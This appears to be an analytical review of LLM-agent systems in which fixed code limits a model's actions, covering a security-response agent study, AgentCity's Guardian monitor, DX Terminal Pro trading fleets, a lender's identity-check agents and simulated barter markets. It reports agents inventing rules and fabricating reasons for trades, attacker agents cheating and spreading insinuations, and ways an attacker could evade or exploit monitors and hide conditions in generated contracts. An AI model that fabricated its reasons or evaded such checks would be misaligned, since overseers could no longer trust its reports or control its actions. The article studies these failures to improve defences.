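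In four of the five failed trials, the code rejected the reports because they lacked the required format. In the fifth, the agent submitted a valid report saying it had not confirmed an attack. Barbieri and colleagues classify this as a valid decision not to act, but it was wrong because the attack was real. Each of the five trials ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files.

In three of the four rejected cases, GPT-4o mini had written an analysis in ordinary prose and never produced a report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written eight reports but included none in its final answer. The code ignored the earlier eight because the agent's conclusion might have changed since. This rule is reasonable when a mistaken block would do serious harm, but here it let the attacker finish because the final answer wasn't in the required format.

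The system could instead have returned the error to the agent and asked for a corrected report, but there was little time for this. The runs in which GPT-4o mini produced no report lasted less than four minutes on average, including the early stages of the attack. Another option is a fallback that needs no report, such as disconnecting a suspicious machine for ten minutes while a person looks at it. Barbieri and colleagues tested neither option.

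GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, produced an acceptable report and a successful block in all six of its trials. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%, and every trial used the same attack scenario. The team had planned 36 runs, but in half of them the model provider rejected the request before the agent could start, mostly because of outdated model names. Excluding these runs makes sense when comparing agents, but in a real attack a rejected request would leave a company as undefended as a failed agent would.

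One successful trial shows why the researchers wanted a model to investigate. An infected web server was communicating with one outside address on two ports. Port 9200 carried traffic from the monitoring system, while a program called splunkd was contacting the attacker on port 8888. GPT-5.2 distinguished the two connections and requested a block on only the second. A fixed rule for the whole address would have either blocked the monitoring traffic or let the attacker's through. A rule blocking port 8888 would have worked, but only if someone had known about the port beforehand.

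Every trial contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would block something when there was no attack. The researchers also did not try to manipulate the agents. An attacker can influence the logs that the agent reads, for instance by giving a program a misleading name. The manifest would limit a deceived agent to requesting blocks, but a block can also do harm. If the attacker misled the agent into reporting the shop's payment provider as hostile, the report could pass every check and the resulting block would halt the shop's refunds.

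### A freeze that an attacker can trigger

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) builds a much larger stop into an economy of agents that belong to different people. The agents vote on how to divide a job, and the result becomes a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can inspect. Software then does the work within the contract's terms. Humans set the basic limits, settle disputes and answer for what their agents do.

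A module called the Guardian monitors each agent as it works. It uses embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Guardian uses these lists to measure how far the agent's current behaviour is from its usual behaviour, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the agent normally varies). Two embedding models from different companies produce separate scores, so a fault in one is less likely to go unnoticed. In one example with a limit of 2, an agent with a score of 1.4 carries on. If it had scored 2.8, the Guardian would have frozen its task until a person reviewed the evidence. More than 40 tool calls or 120 messages on a task also trigger a freeze.

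Repeated freezes lead to an emergency stop for the whole mission. The number needed within 20 minutes depends on the agent's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1,000:

```
freezes needed = 3 + (3 × reputation / 1000), rounded down
```

A new agent starts with a reputation of 500, so its fourth freeze stops the mission, while an agent with a perfect reputation triggers the stop on its sixth. Every freeze counts unless a human reviewer marks it as a false alarm. After an emergency stop, the period for counting that agent's freezes doubles to 40 minutes, which makes another stop easier to trigger.

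An attacker can therefore halt the mission without taking over any agent. They could give an honest agent strange documents to read, so that its reasoning moves away from its usual subjects, or send it messages until it passes the limit of 120. If they manage this on four of a new agent's tasks before a reviewer clears the alarms, everyone's work stops. A competitor might gain from that, or a thief who wants to distract the defenders.

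The freeze that Ruan and Zhang call deterministic depends on a score from models that process text, so an attacker's text can change the decision. Only the comparison of that score with the limit of 2 is deterministic. A hijacked agent may also pay the wrong account without ever coming near the limit if it writes in its normal style.

False alarms could cause trouble even without an attacker. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary readings will be more than two standard deviations above the mean. An agent with 100 independent readings in 20 minutes would average about two false alarms, although requiring both scorers to agree should lower that number. A narrower stop would also do less damage. For example, the shop could suspend payments from one agent while the others kept answering customers.

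The fixed code in this design has a weakness because one of the system's agents writes it, turning each approved plan into a contract. Automatic checks catch forbidden commands and missing steps, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a hidden condition inside an otherwise correct function would pass them. They estimate that human reviewers would notice it 30 to 50% of the time. Once approved, the contract would carry out the attacker's instruction as reliably as a legitimate one.

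None of these estimates is based on measurements. The main experiments, planned for 50 to 1,000 agents, are still in progress, and only a pilot with five agents and simulated contracts has run. One planned test introduces ten agents that avoid work and five that vote as a bloc, but neither group tries to get honest agents frozen.

### Whether a model may decide

One argument for letting only code decide is that an attacker's text can change a model's answer. As Jing notes, the verification standard of OWASP, a software-security non-profit, therefore requires application code or a policy engine to make access decisions for agents, never the model. Code is also cheaper to run. The models in Jing's test cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision, while the gate used no model. When a fixed rule produces a wrong decision, an engineer can reproduce the error, correct it and confirm that the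 correction works.

The argument against fixed rules is that they cover only what someone could specify in advance. Nobody had a rule for the traffic on port 8888, and no list of permitted folders shows whether a deletion serves the owner's purpose. Strict rules also keep agents from completing some tasks, which a low attack success rate doesn't reflect. In tests by Hempel and colleagues, Kairos completed only half as many tasks when automatic refusals replaced its model reviewer.

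Both positions allow a model to propose actions and keep some limits that the model cannot change, but they disagree about cases that the rules leave open. Wrongly approving a payment usually costs more than wrongly blocking one, so it makes sense to let a model object to a payment but not approve one that a rule forbids. Kairos already sets this limit on its reviewer.

Wrongly refusing a defensive action during an intrusion can let the attacker take over the whole network. Fixed code could therefore act by default, for example by isolating a machine whenever the agent fails to deliver a valid report within a minute. But an attacker who learned of this default could take machines offline one after another by setting off false alarms and confusing the agent. Having each isolation expire automatically after a short time would limit the damage. So would exempting the few services the company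 cannot do without, though the attacker would then have good reason to hide in one of them.

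## Financial agents in deployment: fixed limits around a model's decisions

Most systems in which a model proposes actions and fixed code executes them have run only on benchmarks or small test networks, but DX Terminal Pro ran with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each of its 3,505 users funded a vault, a smart contract that held the user's money while an agent traded it. Users deposited 4,984 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. The agents traded twelve memecoins, tokens that have no business behind them and whose prices depend mostly on attention. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, which the system called 7.5 million times.

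DX Research Group (DXRG), the company that ran the event, has published two papers about it. In April, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) described the software around the model. In September, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reported the financial results and a study of a successor. Anyone can inspect the trades on the blockchain, but most of the other figures come from the company's own logs.

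DXRG (2026) promoted the event as a contest between people writing strategies for agents. The contest put pressure on the agents through volatile prices, a 2.3% fee on every trade, and owners' instructions that could be vague or contradictory. Neither paper reports a planned injection campaign. The agents also had little contact with hostile text, because they read market figures and their own owner's strategy, and the list of tokens was fixed. The event therefore tested fixed limits against a model's mistakes, and it gives no attack success rate.

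### From an owner's settings to a settled trade

Owners set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large each trade should be, how long to hold a token and how widely to spread the money. They could also write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date, but they could not choose individual trades. They could still pause the agent and withdraw any ETH not held in tokens.

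Suppose an owner caps each trade at 25% of the vault's available ETH and writes, "Buy FEET if it falls 10% in an hour." The blockchain records both settings. About every five minutes, the software reads the latest settings and puts them in a prompt along with prices, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions. The model must reply with exactly one tool call to buy, sell or observe (do nothing). When FEET falls far enough, the model replies with a call to spend 40% of the ETH on it.

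Ordinary code then checks the call. It rejects malformed calls, unlisted tokens, purchases the vault cannot pay for and trades above the owner's cap, so it rejects this trade. If the model had asked for 20%, the software would have submitted the trade through an operator account. The vault's contract lets that account swap tokens, but not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or call other contracts. Finally, the software stores the prompt, the model's reasoning, the result of the check and the outcome on the blockchain as one linked record.

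| Enforced by code | Written in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The operator account cannot withdraw money | The five sliders |
| No trade exceeds the owner's cap, set between 5% and 100% | The owner's strategies and their priorities |
| The price may move against the trade only by a set tolerance, between 0.1% and 50% | A wait of about 40 minutes before rebuying a token just sold |
| The agent trades only listed tokens | A ban on selling without a specific reason |
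| The vault must hold enough to pay | A ban on inventing rules or thresholds |

Code could have enforced some of the prompt's limits, such as the 40-minute wait, which needs only a clock and a record of past trades. The coded limits were only as tight as the owner made them, and an owner who chose a 100% cap and a 50% price tolerance had very little protection. The cap also applied to each trade separately, so an agent could exceed it by splitting a purchase, as with the shop's ten transfers.

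The restricted operator account is the strongest of these limits. Even an attacker in full control of the model could not have sent a vault's ETH to their own wallet. They might still have profited by buying a token first and then making the agents buy it at a higher price. The contract would have processed those purchases like ordinary trades.

### How often the checks stopped something

Of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. This figure doesn't measure safety, because it leaves out every action the checks rejected. Barton and colleagues give no count of those, so the paper doesn't show how often the model proposed something forbidden. In September, they listed the figure among their limitations because only their own logs support it.

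The agents took roughly 300,000 onchain actions during the event, about one for every 25 calls to the model. The other 24 calls include both decisions to wait and any rejected trades, so the event's totals don't settle the matter either.

A separate internal test, in which models had to construct a correct token swap on Ethereum, gives a rough idea of how much such checks can help. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding DXRG's prompt methods, validation and execution guards raised the rate to 99.9%. These additions removed nearly all of the newer model's remaining errors, but those were errors in building the transaction, and a correctly built swap can still be a bad trade.

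### Instructions the model misread

Before the launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks, testing it on simulated groups of agents and on 3,000 replayed situations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by what had driven each decision. Most of the failures came from how the agents' model interpreted the prompt.

| Failure in testing | Before | After | Change to the prompt |
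|---|---|---|---|
| Selling because of an invented rule | 57% of sales | 3% of sales | Past decisions are context, not precedent; no invented rules |
| Waiting mainly because of fees | 32.5% of decisions to wait | Under 10% | Fees appear beside typical price moves |
| Selling a token that was about to pay compensation | 42.9% of ETH invested | 78.0% of ETH invested | The payout comes before the price crash |
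| Trading less at a higher activity setting | Order of settings inverted | Order restored | No percentage targets |

The invented rules had names such as "Hierarchy rule #2", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The compensation problem arose because the organisers regularly eliminated the token with the lowest market value and paid its holders a share of the leading token. The eliminated token's price crashed first, and agents sold as it fell. In one test they placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

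The position of a sentence mattered as much as its content. When the team moved "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, the ordinary pacing advice came before the instructions that let urgent strategies override it, yet it still accounted for 68.6% of the decisions to wait. A limit that depends on its place in a prompt can weaken whenever someone edits the text around it.

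The improvements also held less well in the live event than the table suggests. Barton and colleagues later found fabrication in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% by the end. In decisions to wait, the rate stayed between 41% and 54% throughout. These figures are not directly comparable with the table's 3%, which covers only sales in testing, but fabrication clearly continued despite the ban. The coded limits still prevented any invented rule from raising the cap on a trade, though they did not stop an agent from selling for an imaginary reason.

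### Valid trades that lost money

DXRG warned participants at the launch that agents "may act unpredictably" and that their money was at risk. The median vault returned 0.492 times what its owner had put in, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet owners as a group withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited. Larger vaults may have lost proportionally less or left more of their ETH untraded, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

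Fees alone could do this much damage. Buying a token and selling it again costs two fees and leaves 0.977 × 0.977, or about 95.5%, of the money. Fifteen such round trips with the whole vault would halve it even if prices never moved. Each trade could satisfy the cap, the price tolerance and the token list, because none of those limits depends on whether the trade is worthwhile. A limit on total fees or losses would have addressed this more directly, but it would also have stopped some agents before their strategy had time to work.

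The agents also traded in waves. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price shown in the other agents' next prompts. In the largest of 3,878 selling waves, agents placed 438 sales of one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. A check on a single vault cannot detect such a wave, and slowing one would require data from the whole market.

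Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Barton and colleagues caution that owners were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who gave specific instructions may have been better traders.

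### The successor on Hyperliquid

From June to August 2026, DXRG ran a second fleet on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetuals, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time. Most traded simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices, and a small number traded real money. The agents could borrow to take larger positions (leverage), and the system forcibly closed a position (liquidation) when its losses had nearly used up the money behind it.

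Barton and colleagues conclude that the surrounding system determined agents' behaviour more than the strategy text did. Each step on the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage. Agents also chose heavily from nine assets listed in the prompt: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most traded. They picked the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. Nobody tested this as an attack, but someone who could push an asset into the top three would influence the fleet without writing any of the prompt.

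The two fleets differed when an owner's text contradicted a slider. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of calls, or 3.95% when their strategy text called for more trading. The paper describes the slider as a constraint that held, although the text multiplied trading by 2.6. On Hyperliquid, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider altogether. The DX Terminal Pro slider was only a line in the prompt, so the model decided how to resolve the conflict. An owner who needs a firm limit on the number of trades must have code that counts them and enforces the limit.

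The largest defect was in position sizing. Median leverage was 5 in all six groups of positions, ordered from the calmest markets to the most volatile, although the most volatile markets moved 5.7 times as much as the calmest. The share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what is already rising) with the highest frequency setting held about 11% of all positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations.

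The team tried to fix this by requiring the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated the distance in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and stating it didn't change how much they risked. Positions opened with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% vs. 1.2%), probably because agents tended to make the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

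A fixed exit rule that automatically closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better. In a paired comparison on the fleet's own positions, it improved the result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules the team examined made the fleet profitable.

Even this rule protects a position only if the protective order exists. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective order, because the system had reached a limit on such orders and did not try again. The agent had already bought by the time those orders failed. Barton and colleagues recommend a single operation that opens the position and places the protective order, so that if one fails, neither takes effect. They rank this above every other change they considered.

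The authors claim no trading edge for either fleet. Over four days in August, the Hyperliquid agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The fleet's recorded losses, mostly in simulated money, reached $217,000 by late July and would have been $148,000 without fees. Real accounts would probably have done worse, since the simulation charged no funding payments, assumed every order filled at the current price, and liquidated positions later than the exchange would. Switching models would not obviously have helped, since three leading models made decisions of statistically indistinguishable quality in a replay of 416 recorded situations.

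One agent's model, working from an old memory, opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. Fixed code can also keep applying a rule after its owner has dropped it.

### An outdated policy at a consumer lender

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check credit applicants' identities at a US consumer lender. A coordinating agent directs others that verify documents, retrieve credit records and look up the lender's policy, then recommends whether to pass the applicant, reject them or refer the case to staff. The old process handled about 100 cases a day, and each typically took two to three days. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, and staff finished the rest within a week.

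Other software extracts the fields the model needs from an applicant's documents and removes personal information, so the model never receives the documents themselves. This gives an attacker much less opportunity for an injection, though a crafted value in a permitted field could still get through. The report includes no attack success rate. According to Guda and colleagues, internal audit rather than attack tests revealed the most consequential failures.

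In the first of these, the lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document reached the system, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until someone did, the agents kept retrieving the old version and demanding the extra check from people who no longer needed it. Neither the agents nor the monitoring software detected the problem. Nobody gained unauthorised access, but the lender may have treated customers unfairly in the legal sense.

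The report is inconsistent about the approval step. In one passage, the delay in approval caused the failure, while in another, the lender introduced the step afterwards as the remedy. In either case, such a step protects against a bad new policy but keeps the old one in force longer.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

The report's reference algorithm for choosing a policy shows how this can happen without any malfunction. In outline, it does the following:

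```
candidates = policies that are approved
             and effective_date <= today <= expiry_date
use the candidate with the highest version number
```

Suppose version 7 requires the extra check and version 8 removes it. Version 8 has arrived but lacks approval, so the first condition excludes it. Version 7 has approval, and nobody has changed its expiry date. The code selects version 7, confirms that the file is intact and records its choice. Each step is correct, but the applicant still faces a requirement the lender has abandoned.

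Deterministic code can check an action against a rule, but it has no information to determine whether the rule still matches what its owner wants. Anderson's reference monitor depends in the same way on the list it enforces. Strict enforcement can make the damage from an outdated rule more uniform, because code imposes the rule on everyone it covers, while a model might occasionally skip it.

This is also why attack tests are poorly suited to finding such errors. A tester looks for ways to make the system break its rules, but here the system was following them. An auditor can find the error by comparing the rules with their purpose or with a newer document, even when every check passed.

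Guda and colleagues prove a theorem about their own design that has the same limit. They call a case compliant if it meets five conditions, including an approved and current policy, permitted tools and a complete record. The theorem states that their final check passes a case exactly when all five hold, provided that every action goes through the checks and nobody can alter the log. But the check relies on the policy store to determine whether a policy is current. The theorem therefore certifies "consistency with the oracles, not the correctness of the oracles themselves", where an oracle is any source that the check trusts without verification. A fully compliant record may still contain a wrong decision about an applicant.

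They propose treating an unapproved newer version as a warning. While version 8 awaits approval, the system would send the affected cases to staff instead of applying version 7. This keeps the approval step and stops the old rule from running unnoticed, but every policy change would lengthen the staff queue. Anyone able to submit a draft policy could also slow the lender down, much as an attacker could freeze work in AgentCity. The repair doesn't help when a policy is out of date and nobody has written a replacement.

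### Logs without a case number

Once an auditor finds a wrong rule, the lender has to find the people it affected. At first the lender could not do this reliably, because the logs from the agents' tools did not include applicants' case numbers. The logs were good enough for fixing software faults, but an auditor could not reliably trace a rejected application back to the documents and policies behind it.

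US law requires a lender that turns down an application to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. When several agents contribute to one recommendation, the lender therefore needs a record of what they passed to each other as well as the final answer.

The lender required the case number in every tool call, which let auditors reconstruct a case from that number alone. Developers had to change and retest every existing tool, because none had been built to accept it. Reviews of access rights also found that the agents used general service accounts with far more permissions than any one case required. Nobody had misused the extra permissions, but the lender could not justify them to an auditor.

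The lender required a working mobile number and a working email address. About one in nine applicants had only one of these, often because they had lost access to an old email account, and they never reached the agents. The rule was current, and the software enforced it correctly. The lender considered an exception but judged a single contact channel too insecure for a credit product and a separate recovery process too expensive. Legitimate customers with only one channel therefore could not be approved automatically, however good their credit.

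## A simulated market with a neutral mediator

DXRG and the lender each set the rules for agents they controlled. When a shop's agent deals with a courier's agent, neither owner can impose rules on the other's agent, and whichever agent delivers first may get nothing back. A mediator removes that risk by carrying out both halves of the exchange. Ng and Shen (2026) compared a mediator with seven other arrangements in a simulated market, then tried to make the mediator fail, in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*.

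### Three goods and a reason to cheat

The market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under their instructions, they owe each other nothing and should maximise only their own payoff. There are three goods, each produced by six agents. An agent gains nothing from consuming its own good, so it has to barter for the other two.

Each agent can trade with seven to nine neighbours, and can message them privately or broadcast to the whole market. In each of 200 rounds, the agents produce, negotiate, trade and consume. A fifth of any unused stock spoils before the next round, and the software rounds the remainder down, so a single leftover unit is lost entirely.

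Suppose Agent 1 makes a unit of A, Agent 7 makes a unit of B, and they agree to swap. Each unit costs 1 to make, and each agent gains 3 from consuming the unit it receives, so an honest exchange leaves both with 3 − 1 = 2. But if Agent 7 takes the A and keeps the B, Agent 1 ends with −1. Agent 7 still ends with 2, and it also has a unit of B to trade with someone else that round. If Agent 7 never made the B, it ends with 3.

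Agents gain by cheating in any single trade, so they have a reason to be honest only because they will meet again. Each agent sees a lifetime record of its dealings with every partner and the details of the last five rounds, and one that has been cheated can warn the whole market.

### How the mediator removes the choice

Before the first round, every agent proposes a design for the mediator. Each design specifies what the mediator does when both sides of a trade delegate it and when only one side does. In either case, the mediator can carry out the trade as offered, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel. The agents then hold an approval vote, in which each may back as many designs as it likes, and the winning design applies until the simulation ends.

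The agents' instructions included an example design in which the mediator carries out the trade if both sides delegate and cancels it if only one does. If Agents 1 and 7 both delegate, the mediator moves both units at once, so Agent 7 can't receive the A and then decide whether to hand over the B. If only Agent 1 delegates, the mediator cancels the trade, and Agent 1 keeps its unit and can offer it elsewhere. Delegating costs nothing, and an honest agent that delegates loses only the option to cheat.

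The mediator is deterministic, although models choose its rules and decide when to use it. It works because the simulation's software controls both goods, and every unit of a good is identical. A mediator that held the shop's refund and a customer's parcel would still need some way to find out what was in the parcel.

The instructions also called delegation the agent's "strongest tool against defection" and advised using it with partners who had cheated before. Agents in the market without a mechanism received no such advice, so it may account for some of the mediator's effect.

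### Eight versions of the market

Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight conditions. The attackers in this phase were simple programs that always cheat. Four joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The payoffs below are averages per honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no attackers | Rounds 151–200, 16 attackers | All 200 rounds |
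|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software completes trades that both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | Software warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Agents rely on messages and memory | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign deals with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
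| Global reputation | Everyone sees each agent's trust score | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Judicial | Victims pay a fee to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation finished 29% above communication alone, and its payoff rose while the number of attackers grew. But it was already 41 points ahead after the first 50 rounds, before any attacker arrived. If it had gained another 41 points in each later quarter, its lead would have reached 164 by the end. The actual lead was 347, so nearly half of it may be unrelated to resisting attack.

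The mediated market gave honest agents a higher total payoff from fewer trades. Agents made 8,330 trades with mediation and 12,563 with communication alone, so trade volume, which Ng and Shen associate with high payoffs, doesn't explain the lead. The honest agents' total payoff divided by the number of trades was about 3.4 with mediation and 1.7 without it. For comparison, an honest swap of single units creates a payoff of 4, or 2 for each side. Less cheating would raise the payoff per trade, and so would less spoilage, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

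Agents sent about 58% of trades through the mediator. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest and suggest that the mediator's availability deterred it. But the attackers always cheat, so this result probably covers only trades between honest agents, who may rarely have cheated each other anyway.

The gains were less evenly shared under mediation than under governance, with Gini coefficients of 0.221 and 0.068 (0 means that everyone earns the same). A platform that has to treat its users alike might prefer governance despite its lower total gains.

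The reputation scores reacted slowly to cheating. Each new score was 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest outcome, which counted as 1 for an honest trade and 0 for a cheat. Scores began at 1, so an attacker who cheated five times in a row would still have a score of 0.59.

### Why contracts and punishment did worse

Contracts are also meant to secure delivery, but they take more steps. One agent proposes terms, the other reviews and signs them, and both must then deliver or pay a penalty of 6. The agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, 708 (21.3%) ended in a breach. Ng and Shen argue that agents saw the penalty as a risk they could avoid by trading directly, and that each breach made the victim less willing to sign again. Honest agents also gained little from the penalty because it was meant to deter cheats.

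Trade volume under contracts was 2,717, about a fifth of the volume with communication alone, yet the payoff was 93% as high. Contracted trades must have been larger or more reliable, unless the count omits some trades.

The two conditions in which agents had to start punishment themselves came last. With costly sanctions, an agent could anonymously spend 1 to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, since every agent would rather let someone else pay to punish a cheat. For the judicial condition, they say the fee of 1 and a fine of 2 for a false complaint discouraged agents from filing.

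Disuse alone can't explain these results, because if agents had ignored the sanctions, the market should have performed about as well as it did with communication alone. Instead, it earned 189 in the first 50 rounds, compared with 318, even with no attackers present. The agents may have punished each other too much, since every point spent on a sanction destroys 4 points in total. If so, spending only about 0.65 points per agent per round would explain the whole gap. Ng and Shen do not report how many sanctions the agents imposed, so this is a guess, but it fits the early losses better than free-riding does.

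They conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Governance complicates that conclusion because it also punished cheating, but did better than communication alone. Under governance, software with fixed rules decided when to warn, fine or suspend an agent, for instance when the agent had cheated in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds. Victims didn't have to pay for the punishment, and agents couldn't use it to retaliate. Whether punishment helped seems to have depended partly on who controlled it.

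### Six attacks and the claim of "bent but not broken"

In the second phase, Ng and Shen replaced the simple attackers with ones that used DeepSeek-V3 to write messages, and revised their instructions over six versions. The new attackers still cheated automatically in every trade and joined on the same schedule as before. Each version ran once against the mediator.

| Attackers | Payoff per honest agent | Change |
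|---|---|---|
| Simple programs | 1556 | – |
| Version 1 | 1773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | 1489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | 1452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5 | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6 | 1350 | −13.3% |

Version 6 combined unverifiable insinuation with decoy offers. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 when they faced the simple attackers. The mediator could still guarantee delivery, but only after two agents had agreed to trade, and the attack made agreements rarer. Ng and Shen report that payoffs dipped after each group of attackers arrived and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds, and they describe the mechanism as weakened but still working.

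By their definition, a mechanism is robust if honest agents keep a positive payoff under the strongest attack, compared with a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack. They report no run of version 6 against communication alone, so that comparison is missing. A positive payoff is easy to achieve, since all eight conditions, even costly sanctions, kept one against the simple attackers. With communication alone, the payoff fell by only 11% between the first quarter and the last, although nearly half the traders were attackers by then. Since this market did not collapse without a mediator, its survival with one is weak evidence that the mediator protected it.

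Each version was run only once, which further weakens the comparison. Version 1 raised the honest agents' payoff by 14%, about as much as version 6 lowered it. Ng and Shen say the first attackers accidentally helped by creating more opportunities to trade, but that is hard to reconcile with attackers who never deliver anything. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If it can move the result by 14%, it could also have produced much of the loss under version 6. All the mediation runs had the same design until round 51, so comparing their first 50 rounds would have given a rough measure of chance variation, but the paper tabulates only the runs' totals.

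Nobody attacked the mediator itself. Version 6's instructions covered how to vote on the mediator's design, but the agents had voted before round 1, and the attackers arrived at round 51. A real platform would probably have to revise its rules after new members joined. In such a vote, the 16 attackers could all have approved one harmful design, and it would have been certain to lose only if at least 17 of the 18 honest agents had approved the same alternative. A harmful rule could, for example, complete one agent's side of a trade while letting the other agent keep its goods.

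### CoopEval and the cost of a difficult mechanism

Ng and Shen took the idea of a mediator designed by vote from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared mechanisms in much simpler games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, if both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

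Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The first player's payoffs are then:

| First player's choice | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates directly | Other player defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. A selfish player who works this out will delegate. But if each player expects the other to defect directly, neither gains by switching to delegation. Tewolde and colleagues prove the same two points more generally. With a mediator, contracts, enough repetition or a sufficiently detailed reputation system, selfish players can reach any outcome that all of them prefer to a stable outcome of the original game.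 But in the social dilemmas they tested, universal defection also remains stable.

The experiments covered six models in four games, with over 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.072 without a mechanism, 0.227 and 0.321 with two forms of reputation, 0.587 with repetition, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts.

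Ng and Shen's market survived on communication alone partly because its agents met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered how each had behaved. CoopEval counts this kind of repetition as a mechanism. Its condition without a mechanism was a single encounter, in which recent models nearly always defected. Ng and Shen's baseline was therefore closer to CoopEval's repeated games than to its single encounters.

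Contracts and mediation rank in opposite order in the two studies. A CoopEval contract is a single set of payments that depend on the players' actions. The players vote on it once, and if they all accept, software applies it. In the market, agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each deal, and either side could still breach it. CoopEval's mediator also did worse because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, mediation and contracts both reached almost exactly 1.

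Not every mediator the players proposed made delegation a stable choice. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80 to 89% did. The rate was about 22% lower in the two harder games, one of which had three players. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough, but the mediator's protection depends on the players recognising that proposal.

Tewolde, the lead author, has since warned against generalising from these scores. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, he calls them "a starting point rather than a verdict" because each mechanism had only one or two implementations. Tests against deceptive adversaries are still under way. He also warns that agents can cooperate at someone else's expense, and a mediator that helps two honest traders would help two price-fixers just as well.

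### Fines for agents that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress collusion with penalties. In their simulation, two agents run competing firms that sell the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and the more the two firms make of a product in total, the lower its price. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can learn to divide the market so that each dominates one product and faces little competition.

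The penalties follow a governance graph, a public file that lists each firm's possible statuses and the permitted moves between them. A firm goes from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can work its way back. A program called the Oracle uses fixed thresholds, with no language model, to look for signs of collusion, such as one firm making nearly all of a product. A second program, the Controller, applies only the penalties that the file allows and logs each one. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

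For a selfish firm, the expected penalty has to outweigh the extra profit from collusion:

```
chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit
```

If collusion earns a firm an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty must be at least $2,000 to remove the incentive to collude. This deterrent relies on the firm caring about its own profit, not about fair competition.

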